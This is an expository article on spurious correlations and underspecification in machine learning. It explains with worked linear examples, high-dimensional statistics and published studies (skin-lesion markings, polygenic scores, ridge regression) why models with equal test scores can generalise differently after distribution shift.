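# Spurious correlations in high-dimensional data and why models that fit equally well generalise differently

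## How several features can fit the same training data

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between some property of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but fails in some setting where people later use the model. A common example is a model that must tell cows from camels in photographs. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the model can label nearly every photograph correctly from the ground alone, but it then mislabels a cow in a desert. A second model that uses the animal's shape may score the same on the usual tests without making this mistake.

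Here, a model is a program with adjustable numbers called weights. Each training example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, which is the answer the model should give. Training sets the weights so that the model's predictions match the labels. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use to predict the label, such as the outline of an animal, the colour of the ground, or a mark in the corner of an X-ray.

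The training distribution is the source of the training examples, with its particular mix of animals, places, cameras and photographers. Developers normally set some examples aside at random before training and score the finished model on them. This held-out test, or i.i.d. test (for "independent and identically distributed"), detects models that have only memorised their training examples. Because the split is random, the held-out examples come from the training distribution, but later inputs may not. A difference between the training distribution and the source of those later inputs is called a distribution shift, and the inputs are called out-of-distribution.

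A core feature predicts the label in every setting where people intend to use the model. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not in at least one of those settings. A model that relies on a spurious feature is using a shortcut.

Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed the machine-learning literature in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* and found very few papers that kept to this sense. Researchers mostly asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it generalised, whether a human would use it, or whether it did harm. The causal sense is poorly suited to prediction, as one of Bell and Wang's examples shows. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the link between brightness and tide is not causal, but it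 is stable and a forecaster could use it.

Which features are spurious also depends on the model's purpose, so nobody can identify them from the dataset alone. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The background is spurious if the user wants to know the kind of bird, but if the user wants to know the habitat, the background is relevant and the bird's own features are spurious.

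### Two features and one label

Suppose that each input has only two features, *core* and *spurious*, and that each takes the value +1 or −1. The label y is also +1 or −1. On every training example the two features agree with each other and with the label. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the sum:

prediction = sign(a · core + b · spurious)

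On a training example both features equal y, so the sum is (a + b) · y, which has the sign of y whenever a + b is above 0. Every such pair of weights scores 100% on both the training data and the held-out test, since the features agree there too.

When the features disagree, the core feature still equals y but the spurious one equals −y, so the sum is (a − b) · y. The model is right only if a exceeds b. If the features disagree on half of the later inputs, a model with weights (0.9, 0.1) still scores 100%, but a model with weights (0.4, 0.6) scores 50% because it gets all of that half wrong.

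A finer measure than accuracy would not distinguish the two models. Both pairs of weights add up to 1, so the models produce the same sum on every training example, and any error calculated from that sum is the same for both. More data from the same source would not distinguish them either, because even a million more examples would show only that a + b should be positive.

The two models differ because their training started from different weights. Suppose that training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, here the squared difference between the sum and the label. The two features have the same value on every example, so each step changes a and b by the same amount, and the gap between them stays constant. Training settles where a + b = 1. A run that starts at (0.5, −0.3) therefore ends at (0.9, 0.1), and a run that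 starts at (−0.1, 0.1) ends at (0.4, 0.6). The starting weights normally depend on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, which people choose without considering which feature the model will rely on.

The same ambiguity arises in real networks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three also work on test pictures drawn from the same distribution. The network had learned to use location, and its performance fell to random guessing when location no longer matched the label.

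### The near-optimal set and underspecification

The standard formal account comes from D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Let F be the class of models under consideration, in the example all pairs (a, b). Let P be the training distribution, and let R(f) be the average error of a model f on examples from P, which the held-out test estimates. The 2020 version of the paper writes F* for the models in F whose error is close to the best. With an explicit tolerance ε, the definition reads:

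F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R(best model in F) + ε }

This is the near-optimal set, also called the Rashomon set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to work by Breiman in 2001 and by Fisher and co-authors in 2019. Definitions differ in detail. In practice nobody knows the best possible model, so *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures the tolerance from the test-set error of a reference model that already performs well.

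In the two-feature example, if error is the share of wrong predictions, the near-optimal set is the half-plane where a + b is above 0. The line a = b cuts that half-plane in half. Models on one side of the line stay accurate after the shift, while those on the other side misclassify every input where the two features disagree.

Underspecification is a property of the training procedure. D'Amour and colleagues use the word "pipeline" for everything a developer does to train and validate a model, and they call a pipeline underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. A developer can reduce underspecification without changing the class of models. For example, a rule that always made a larger than b would leave the near-optimal set as large as before, but the pipeline could then return only models from the good half. In *How Underspecification Presents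 Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines the degree of underspecification as the share of the model class taken up by the largest group of models that all have low training and validation error but make different predictions from one another on almost all out-of-distribution inputs. Read literally, the last condition is too strict, because three models cannot all disagree about the same input when there are only two labels. But it is right to focus on out-of-distribution disagreement. As Teney and colleagues point out, the Rashomon set by itself involves no out-of-distribution data, and a large set of models that all behave alike after a shift would not be a problem.

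Some evidence suggests that the size of a near-optimal set is a poor guide to how much its models disagree, even without a distribution shift. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks on each of several standard datasets, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the initial weights often produced smaller near-optimal sets than varying the order of the data, but the models in those smaller sets disagreed more about individual inputs. Some models also made the same prediction for the same input while apparently relying on different features. This last finding depends on attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, and Apicella and colleagues do not present it as proof of what the networks compute internally.

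### Chance, structural failure and ties

A model may rely on a spurious feature because that feature fits the training data as well as others do. The correlation may also be an accident of a small sample, or a real regularity of the training distribution that lowers the held-out error of any model that uses it. These three causes call for different responses, and someone who has only the failed model may not know which one occurred.

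A chance match is the easiest kind to detect. A feature that is unrelated to the label, and takes each of its two values half the time, will match all the labels in a set of ten examples with probability 1 in 1,024, so at least one such match becomes more likely as the number of features grows. The match disappears in a fresh sample. If the spurious feature in the two-feature example matched the labels only by chance, the model with weights (0.4, 0.6) would score about 50% on the held-out test itself, and its developer would immediately see that something was wrong.

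Careless data collection can produce spurious correlations that are easily mistaken for chance ones. Suppose that every waterbird picture in a collection carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* classes this correlation as sampling-induced, because it comes from how people gathered the pictures and not from the world. A random split puts signed waterbirds in the held-out set too, so testing on that set cannot reveal that the correlation is spurious.

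D'Amour and colleagues use the term structural failure for cases in which the spurious feature improves performance on the training distribution, so that good held-out performance conflicts with good behaviour in use. The example becomes such a case if the core feature matches the label on 90% of training examples and the spurious feature on 95%. A model with b greater than a follows the spurious feature whenever the two disagree, so it scores 95% on the held-out test, while a model with a greater than b scores 90%. If the spurious feature later matches the label only half the time, the first model's score falls to 50% and the second's stays at 90%. A developer who picks the model with the best held-out score will therefore always pick the one that does worse after the change.

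*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) reports such a reversal. Its models use numerical descriptors of a mathematical problem to predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on it. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the scale of the scores changes many descriptors but not the algorithms' relative performance. On the original test problems, a model with all 59 descriptors reached an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect prediction), while a model with only the descriptors that stretching cannot alter reached 0.45. On stretched problems, the full model fell to 0.23 while the restricted one stayed at 0.45.

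D'Amour and colleagues give a medical example. Dermatologists often mark the skin around a suspicious lesion with surgical ink, so ink can predict cancer in a collection of clinical photographs. The study behind the example, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), tested a neural network that had been trained on more than 120,000 images and approved in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without violet ink. The network correctly identified 84.1% of the moles as benign without ink but 45.8% with it, which raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58. When the researchers cropped the marked images to the lesion, it correctly identified 97.2%.

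Each lesion served as its own comparison, so the ink almost certainly changed the network's output. It is less certain why the network had learned to respond to ink. The researchers say that a predominance of markings in the melanoma training images "may have" caused it. This explanation is the natural one, but it is an inference, because they did not retrain the network to test it.

Tanaka and colleagues call a feature spurious if during training it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, and during use it carries none. This definition describes structural failure well but doesn't cover ties, which need a separate account. In the original two-feature example, the core feature already equals the label, so the spurious feature adds no information, but a model can still rely on it.

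D'Amour and colleagues derive a testable prediction from this difference. If the failure is structural, every retrained copy of the model should have the same defect, because relying on the spurious feature improves held-out performance each time. If the features predict equally well and nothing in the pipeline favours one over another, copies that differ only in their random seed can behave differently after a shift. D'Amour and colleagues found such variation in several fields, and it still occurs in recent systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recogniser with six seeds and found that word error rates spanned 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings and 8.57 points on a different collection.

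When copies of a model have equal held-out scores but otherwise differ greatly, the held-out test has not fully determined what they learned. A defect shared by every copy may still not be structural, because a training method may pick the same one of several equally good solutions every time. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, built a task from handwritten digits in which the digit alone determined the label, and added a two-valued "colour" that tended to agree with the label. They then fitted the max-margin classifier, the linear rule that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Each dataset has only one such rule, so there is no random seed to vary. The classifier relied on the colour even though the colour added no accuracy beyond what the digit could provide, and the stronger the link between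 colour and label had been in training, the worse the classifier did when they reversed the link.

A better check for structural failure is to train a model on the core features alone, if they can be isolated, and compare its held-out score with the full model's. Tanaka and colleagues' restricted model had an R² 0.40 lower, so in their case using the shortcut did improve the held-out score. If the restricted model scores as well as the full one, the core features were sufficient and the training procedure produced a model that relies on something else. The distinction matters when correcting the model. In the 90%/95% version of the example, a developer who insists on the core feature gives up five points of held-out accuracy and may have to justify that to people who read the benchmark. In the tied version, the developer can choose the better model without losing held-out accuracy, but needs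 some other source of information to identify it.

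## Why high-dimensional data can be fitted in many ways

The two-feature example contains a tie by design, but ties and near-ties arise on their own in real data with many input dimensions. The dimension of an input is the number of separate values that describe it. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a tissue sample in which a laboratory has measured the activity of each gene has tens of thousands. A dataset seldom contains enough examples to determine the role of each value. Collecting more examples from the same source would remove some of the resulting ambiguity, but no number of them would remove all of it.

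### Correlations that arise by chance

The correlation between a feature and a label lies between −1 and 1. If the two are unrelated, it is 0 on average, but in a finite sample it is almost never exactly 0. Its standard deviation over n examples is about 1/√n, so with 60 examples an unrelated feature typically has a correlation of about 0.1 or −0.1.

A search over many features finds the largest correlation, and the largest is far from typical. The probability that a normally distributed quantity lies more than t standard deviations from its mean falls roughly like e^(−t²/2). Among p independent features, the most extreme one therefore lies near the t at which p · e^(−t²/2) equals 1, which is √(2 ln p). Dividing by √n converts this back to a correlation:

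largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln p / n)

For 1,000 features this is about 0.48 with 60 examples and 0.05 with 6,000. The approximation is slightly too high. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) gives a more accurate version with an extra term, which lowers the 0.48 to about 0.44.

Both versions require ln p to be much smaller than n. With 10 examples and 1,000 features, the simple formula gives 1.18, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. In *Efficient test-based variable selection for high-dimensional linear models*, Gong, Zhang and Liu (2017) derived a distribution for the largest chance correlation that works even for very small samples, provided the features are independent and normally distributed. Its median in this example is about 0.88. For any fixed number of examples, the largest chance correlation approaches 1 as the number of features grows.

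Combinations of features fit noise even better than single features do. Fan, Han and Liu (2014), in *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, drew 60 examples of 800 independent variables, treated the first variable as the target and recorded its largest correlation with any other. They repeated this 1,000 times, then did the same with 6,400 variables and found higher largest correlations. They also searched for the four irrelevant variables whose weighted sum best matched the target. There are about 17 billion sets of four in the smaller simulation and 70 trillion in the larger one. With 6,400 variables, the best four matched the target so closely that Fan, Han and Liu call them "practically indistinguishable" from it. If the target had been a gene that causes a disease, four unrelated genes would have predicted the disease about as well in that sample.

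Fan, Shao and Zhou show why a combination of features can correlate with the outcome more strongly by chance than any single feature does. If the features are independent and the sample is large enough, the square of the combined correlation is close to the sum of the squares of the largest individual correlations. Four features that each have a chance correlation of 0.3 with the outcome have a combined correlation of about 0.6.

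Fan, Shao and Zhou turn this into a test for an analyst who has selected s features out of p and found a good fit. The test keeps the real feature values, replaces the label with random noise, finds the s features that fit the noise best, and repeats this many times. The resulting correlations show how good a fit chance alone can produce. If the analyst's fit is no better than the 90th or 95th percentile of these values, they call the discovery spurious. They use the word only for chance correlations, which is narrower than the earlier definition of a spurious feature.

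Their main example uses gene-activity data from 90 people, 45 Japanese and 45 Han Chinese. The task is to predict the activity of one gene, CHRNA6, from 47,292 other measurements, each made by a probe that responds to a particular gene. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most weights to zero, kept 25 probes. Predictions from a model refitted on those 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values, but the best 25 probes typically reach 0.995 when the values being predicted are pure noise. Smaller models did better in this comparison. A two-probe model reached 0.69, above the 0.60 that noise exceeds only one time in ten. A three-probe model barely passed the same test, at 0.701 against 0.690, and a four-probe model failed it.

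Failing the test means that the sample is too small to separate the finding from chance. The fit may still include real features, because the lasso does not search for the best possible subset of features, while the benchmark does. Fan, Shao and Zhou simulated data with 400 features, four of which influenced the label. With 100 examples, the fitted model failed the test in 40% to 70% of runs, and more often when the features were more strongly correlated with one another. With 160 examples, it failed in 2.5% to 19.5% of runs.

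Choosing a model by its score on unseen examples only partly protects against spurious features. In another simulation with 160 examples and four real features, Fan, Shao and Zhou used cross-validation, which holds out each part of the training data in turn, to decide how many features the lasso should keep, and it kept 35. When they instead stopped adding features once the fit no longer beat chance, the model had 15, including all four real ones.

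Some unwanted correlations in wide datasets are real rather than the result of chance. A scientist who collects thousands of measurements will probably include some that are related to the target through a common cause or through the way people gathered the data. Fan, Han and Liu looked for such correlations in 148 samples from a prostate-cancer dataset. They fitted a linear model that predicted one gene's activity from 37 others, selected from 12,718. Then they measured how strongly the model's errors correlated with each gene, and repeated the measurement after shuffling the samples, which breaks every real link. The original data contained more large correlations than the shuffled data, so chance alone did not explain them. A larger sample would have made these correlations easier to see.

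### Exact fits and the smallest norm

When features outnumber examples, even a perfect fit leaves most of a linear model undetermined. Such a model has one weight per feature, and to fit n examples exactly, its p weights must satisfy n equations, one for each example:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_p x_p = y

If there are more features (p) than examples (n) and no example is a weighted sum of the others, the solutions form a flat space of dimension p − n. With one example and two features, this space is a line such as a + b = 1. For the gene data, with 47,292 probes and 90 people, the space would have 47,202 dimensions.

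Two exact fits differ by a set of changes to the weights that cancel out on every training example. If a new input is not a weighted sum of the training inputs, some such set of changes will alter its output. An analyst can scale those changes up or down to produce any output for that input while still fitting the training data exactly.

The training method determines which exact fit a developer gets. Each step of gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, they remain a weighted sum of these inputs, and only one exact fit has that form. It is also the fit with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), because any other exact fit equals this one plus a change at right angles to it, which increases the norm by Pythagoras's theorem. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar,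 Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021), a survey of models that fit their training data perfectly, describes how much of the theory began with this smallest-norm fit. In the two-feature example, the smallest-norm fit is (0.5, 0.5), which gives an output of 0 whenever the features disagree.

The result is worse when there are more spurious features. Suppose there are ten features, one core and nine spurious, and all ten equal the label on every training example. Any ten weights that add up to 1 fit the data exactly. Putting all the weight on the core feature gives a sum of squared weights of 1, while a weight of 0.1 on each feature gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. That is the smallest possible value for weights that fit the data, so gradient descent from zero ends there. On a training input with label 1, the output is 1. If the nine spurious features then flip sign and the core feature does not, the output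 is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model predicts the wrong label with a margin almost as large as it had for the right one.

With m spurious features, the core feature's weight is 1/(m + 1) and the output after the flip is (1 − m)/(1 + m). The output is 0 for one spurious feature, −0.8 for nine and −0.98 for ninety-nine. Each extra feature that tracks the label in training reduces the core feature's weight, even though it adds no information.

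Spreading the weight can also protect a model. In the ten-feature example, the output keeps the right sign if at most four of the nine spurious features flip. If each flips independently on 10% of inputs, five or more flip on fewer than one input in 1,000. But if all nine describe the background of a photograph, they probably flip together, and the same 10% rate makes the model wrong on 10% of inputs. The number of spurious features therefore matters less than whether one change in conditions can reverse most of them at once.

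Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, call this loss of weight "bleeding" of the signal and explain it with waves of different frequencies. When a wave is measured only at evenly spaced points, many faster waves pass through the same points. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) calls features that agree at every sampled point exact aliases. *Generalization despite overfitting in quantum machine learning models* (2022) considers a case where the model has m + 1 times as many waves as sampled points, which gives the true wave m aliases. The smallest-norm fit divides the weight evenly among the true wave and its aliases, leaving very little on the true frequency.

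A model with ten times as many waves as data points has the same weights as in the ten-feature example, but the ambiguity is easier to detect. Waves that match at the sampled points (aliases) differ elsewhere, so testing at other points reveals the bad fit, and denser sampling can correct it. The ten features, like the two in the earlier example, also agree on held-out inputs, so a held-out test can't distinguish them.

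A preference for models with few features does not identify the core feature either. The usual way to express that preference is to minimise the sum of the absolute weights, but in the ten-feature example this sum is 1 for the core feature alone, any spurious feature alone and the even mixture. Muthukumar and colleagues also found that when a model must fit noisy labels exactly, sparse methods concentrate the noise on a few features that happen to match it. The smallest-norm fit can spread the noise over many features, where it does less harm, although this spreading also dilutes the signal.

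This geometry applies most directly to models that fit their training data perfectly. Dar and colleagues exclude the pretraining of large language models from their standard case, because such models are often trained on each piece of text only once or a few times and need not reach an error near zero. But ties can also occur without a perfect fit. If two features always agree in the training data, those data cannot distinguish between them, whether the model fits exactly or only roughly.

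### Near-duplicates in genetic data

Outside constructed problems, features often agree on almost every example but rarely on all of them. Polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait from a person's genes, involve thousands of such features. A score is usually a weighted sum over genetic variants, the places in the genome where people differ. Variants that lie close together tend to be inherited together, so they carry nearly the same information. The data may therefore show that a group of variants is associated with a trait without showing which of them matters. Analysts usually sort the variants into clusters and keep one representative of each.

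D'Amour and colleagues, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested how much the choice of representative matters. They used data from the UK Biobank, a large health study, to predict fluid pressure inside the eye, which is relevant to glaucoma risk. They found 4,054 variants associated with eye pressure and sorted them into 129 clusters, averaging about 31 variants each. Then they assembled 1,000 sets containing one variant from each cluster. A standard program called PLINK chose the first set, and they drew the other 999 at random.

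For each set, D'Amour and colleagues trained a linear model on 82,309 British people, with age, sex and body mass index as additional inputs. They tested it on 9,662 other British people and on 14,898 people they labelled "non-British" because their genetic profiles lay further from the British median.

The 1,000 models had about the same error on the British test. On the non-British test, their errors were higher and varied much more. Most models still did better there than one that used no genetic data, but by widely varying amounts. PLINK's set did slightly better than the random ones on the British test and no better on the non-British test.

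D'Amour and colleagues also compared how the two tests ranked the models. The rank correlation was 0.135, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.20. A correlation of 1 would mean that both tests put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

The non-British group was the larger of the two, so the wider spread is not simply noise from a small test. The low rank correlation is harder to interpret, because the models were so close on the British test that their order there must be partly random, and randomness in either ranking lowers the correlation. Either way, the British test gives very little help in choosing a model that works well elsewhere.

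The experiment does not show which variants affect eye pressure directly. The spread probably arises because variants that tend to be inherited together in one population are less tightly linked in another. A variant that served as a proxy for a nearby causal variant in the British data would then be a poor proxy in other populations.

Each of these models had about 130 weights and was trained on more than 80,000 people, so the training data determined its weights well. The ambiguity came from the choice of variants, which was made before training began. Counting a model's parameters is therefore not a reliable way to check for underspecification.

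Near-duplicates also make it hard to remove a suspect feature. D'Amour and colleagues deleted the time of day from the inputs of a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records, then retrained it. Its held-out score did not fall, and they could still recover the time of day from the model's internal activity with 85% accuracy.

### Equal error and different weak points

In the genetic experiment, people chose different inputs for each model. D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a case in which the inputs are the same and the random choice lies inside the model. A random-feature model is a neural network with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights, W, is random and never changes. Training adjusts only the second set, θ:

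f(x) = θ · σ(Wx)

σ is a simple function applied to each number, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each draw of W gives the model a different set of features computed from the same input. The labels in the analysis are a linear function of the input, with no noise. When there are more hidden units than examples, training selects the exact fit with the smallest norm.

The analysis covers the limit in which the numbers of examples, hidden units and input dimensions all grow in fixed proportion. In that limit, nearly every draw of W gives the same held-out error, but the resulting models make different mistakes. If two models each have a mean squared error of R, the mean squared difference between their outputs is 0 when their errors are identical and 2R when their errors are uncorrelated. This difference was small when there were few hidden units per example. As the number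 of hidden units grew, it rose close to 2R and stayed there over a wide range, so the models' errors were almost uncorrelated.

The same change to the inputs can therefore greatly increase one model's error and barely affect another's. D'Amour and colleagues found a direction in the input space that affected one model's output but not the true label. Adding the same small vector in that direction to every test input roughly tripled that model's error. A model with an independently drawn W was sensitive to a different direction, so its error barely changed. Simulations with 80 input dimensions agreed with the calculation.

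The shift is artificial, since constructing it requires the chosen model's weights. A new camera or a new hospital does not change the inputs in a direction selected to harm one particular model, so the threefold increase is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary changes. But the calculation applies to every model trained in this way, so each has its own weak direction, which a developer cannot find from the model's held-out score. A developer who tests one trained copy under a shift and finds no damage cannot assume that a retrained copy will withstand the same shift. D'Amour and colleagues argue that practical systems behave similarly, based on separate experiments on deep networks.

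### What more data of the same kind can settle

Larger samples are very effective at reducing chance correlations. By the formula, keeping the largest chance correlation near 0.05 takes about 5,500 examples for 1,000 features and about 11,000 for a million, so multiplying the number of features by 1,000 only doubles the number of examples needed.

Adding an example also removes one dimension from the space of exact fits, provided the example is not a weighted sum of earlier ones. In the ten-feature data, every example after the first is a multiple of the first, so the space of exact fits keeps its nine dimensions.

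Near-duplicate features fall between these extremes. In ordinary linear regression, when two features have a correlation of ρ, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. An analyst therefore needs about 50 times as many examples to estimate the weights with the same precision when the correlation is 0.99, and about 500 times as many when it is 0.999. When the correlation is exactly 1, the two weights can't be estimated separately from any number of examples.

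D'Amour and colleagues relate this last case to positivity, a condition in causal inference that roughly requires every relevant combination of feature values to have some chance of appearing in the data. If the core and spurious features never disagree in the training distribution, the combinations that would distinguish them have probability zero, so more data from that distribution does not help. More data does not help with structural failures either, because it only makes the estimate of the spurious feature's advantage more precise.

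One example in which the spurious features disagree with the core feature can rule out fits that a million examples in which they agree would not. Suppose a developer adds to the ten-feature data one example with label 1, on which the core feature is 1 and all nine spurious features are −1. Let c be the core feature's weight and s the sum of the other nine weights. The original examples require c + s = 1 and the new one requires c − s = 1, so c must be 1 and s must be 0. The smallest-norm fit then gives every spurious feature a weight of zero. Because real data contain noise and real features rarely disagree so completely, a developer would in practice need more than one such example.

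## Why a lower test error can come with more reliance on a spurious feature

When the core and spurious features sometimes disagree, more data lets a linear model estimate a separate weight for each, which can remove its reliance on the spurious feature. But developers usually add a penalty on large weights and choose its strength by held-out error, and this can bring the reliance back. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proved that, under certain conditions, the penalty with the lowest held-out error produces a model that relies on the spurious feature, and that a slightly stronger penalty would increase this reliance.

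In Bombari and Mondelli's setting, the label depends only on the core feature and random noise. The spurious feature predicts the label only because it is correlated with the core feature, and it carries no information that the core feature lacks. The result therefore differs from structural failure, where the spurious feature lowers held-out error because it does carry such information.

### The penalty in ridge regression

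Ordinary linear regression chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error on the training examples. Ridge regression minimises a different sum:

average squared error + λ · (sum of squared weights)

The developer sets λ, which is zero or positive. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes λ as controlling the trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the weights small. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary regression, and as λ grows, all the weights shrink towards zero.

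The penalty is useful because training labels contain noise. If two features are strongly correlated, the data contain little information about how to divide the weight between them, so noise can push one weight far up and the other far down with little effect on the training error. The penalty discourages such extreme weights. It also pulls the weights away from their true values, but up to a point this adds less error than the penalty removes by reducing the effect of noise. Developers therefore try several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest held-out error.

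### How to measure the reliance

Bombari and Mondelli divide each input into a core part x and a spurious part s. In a photograph of a boat, x could be the boat and s the blue water around it. To measure how much a model relies on the water, they replace the boat with the foreground of an unrelated picture, such as a truck, and leave the water in place. If the output still tends to follow the original label, "boat", the water must be the reason. Writing y for the original label and x̃ for the unrelated core part, their measure is:

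C = Cov( f(x̃, s), y )

The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to rise together and zero if they are unrelated. A model that ignores s therefore has C = 0. In a linear model with one core and one spurious variable, the x̃ term drops out, and C is the spurious weight times the covariance between s and y.

A large C implies a large error when the correlation breaks. Suppose the model's outputs and the true values both have mean 0 and variance 1. Bombari and Mondelli show that if the core and spurious parts become independent, the mean squared error is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²), which is 0.04 when C is 0.2 and 0.4 when C is 0.6. This is only a lower bound, so a small C does not guarantee a small error.

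### Without a penalty, C averages zero

When λ = 0 and only one set of weights minimises the training error, the fitted weights equal the true weights plus an error that comes entirely from the label noise. The true weight on every spurious variable is zero and the noise averages zero, so C averages zero over repeated draws of the noise. If the examples greatly outnumber the inputs, C is also close to zero in nearly every fit.

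The solution is unique only if there are at least as many examples as inputs and no input is an exact linear combination of the others. The example with ten identical features fails this requirement, and its smallest-norm fit puts nine tenths of the weight on spurious features even with no explicit penalty on the weights.

### With a penalty, the features share the weight

For λ above zero, Bombari and Mondelli derive a formula that C approaches as the numbers of examples and inputs grow together. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, which lists the variance of each input and the covariance of each pair. Let w* be the true weights and I the identity matrix. In calculating C, the fitted weights can be replaced by

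w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σ w*

These are the weights that ridge regression would give with unlimited data and a penalty of τ. The effective penalty τ is larger than λ in a finite sample and approaches λ as the sample grows.

Two variables are enough to see what the formula implies. Suppose that the core and the spurious variable each have variance 1, that their correlation is 0.9, and that the label equals the core variable exactly, so the true weights are (1, 0). With an effective penalty of 0.1, the core weight a and the spurious weight b must satisfy:

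1.1a + 0.9b = 1

0.9a + 1.1b = 0.9

The solution is a = 0.725 and b = 0.225, so C is 0.225 × 0.9 = 0.2025. The model puts almost a quarter of its total weight on a variable it does not need. The table compares this solution with two models that use only the core variable.

| Weights (core, spurious) | Mean squared error | 0.1 × sum of squared weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
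| (0.909, 0) | 0.008 | 0.083 | 0.091 |
| (0.725, 0.225) | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.073 |

The first model makes no errors but incurs the full penalty for a weight of 1. The second has the best weight for a model that uses only the core variable. The third has the lowest total because squaring gives one large weight a larger penalty than two smaller ones with the same sum. The two variables usually have similar values, so moving some weight from one to the other reduces the penalty and barely changes the output.

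Once the penalty has reduced the core weight to 0.725, the spurious variable improves the predictions. With that core weight and no spurious weight, the error would be 0.076 instead of 0.015. But the fitted model's error rises to 0.126 if the correlation vanishes, and to 0.238, about 16 times the held-out error, if the correlation reverses to −0.9.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* shows that when a spurious feature is no longer related to the label, the error splits into two parts. The first is the error the model would make if its output were averaged over the spurious feature. Here it is 0.275² ≈ 0.076, and it arises because the core weight is too small. The second is the variation in the output that the spurious feature causes. Here it is 0.225² ≈ 0.051, and it is the direct result of relying on that feature. Before rounding, the two parts add up to the error of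 0.126.

C falls again under very strong penalties, but only because every weight approaches zero. At an effective penalty of 10, the core weight is 0.085, the spurious weight is 0.075, and C is 0.07. The spurious weight is then 88% of the core weight, compared with 31% at a penalty of 0.1. This ratio matters more than C if a classifier uses only the sign of the output.

### Correlation and simplicity

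Two properties of the data strongly affect C. One is how strongly the spurious feature correlates with the core feature. In the two-variable example, with the effective penalty fixed at 0.1, C is 0.03 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.20 for 0.9 and 0.43 for 0.99. With many variables, Bombari and Mondelli measure this dependence by the variance left in the spurious part once the core part is known. They prove an upper bound on C that rises as this remaining variance falls.

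The other property is the largest eigenvalue of the feature's covariance matrix, which is their account of simplicity. A feature made of many numbers, such as the pixels of a background, varies more in some directions than in others, and this eigenvalue is its variance in the direction where it varies most. The pixels of a plain background become bluer or greyer together, so one direction accounts for much of their variance and the eigenvalue is large. The upper limit on C rises with this eigenvalue too.

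A model needs only small weights to use a feature with a large eigenvalue. Suppose that 100 background pixels all have the same value. A weight of 0.01 on each has the same effect on the output as a weight of 1 on a single pixel, but the sum of squared weights is 0.01 instead of 1. A single variable with a larger scale also needs a smaller weight. In the two-variable example, keeping the correlation at 0.9 and doubling the spurious variable's standard deviation raises C from 0.20 to 0.26, while halving it lowers C to 0.11.

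Bombari and Mondelli's simulations do not fully separate the effect of simplicity from that of correlation. They raised the largest eigenvalue while holding fixed the variance that the core feature leaves unexplained, and C rose. But this change also means that the core feature explains a larger share of the total variance, so the correlation rises too. In their design, raising the eigenvalue from 2 to 15 raises the correlation from about 0.87 to 0.98, so some of the increase in C comes from correlation rather than simplicity.

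Whitening tests the eigenvalue account more directly. It transforms the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, which removes the advantage of high-variance directions. In the two-variable example, whitening the inputs before applying a penalty of 0.1 gives weights of (0.909, 0), so the model no longer relies on the spurious feature. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) tried this on real data in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, fitting linear classifiers to the internal activity of trained networks. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is the spurious feature, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points.

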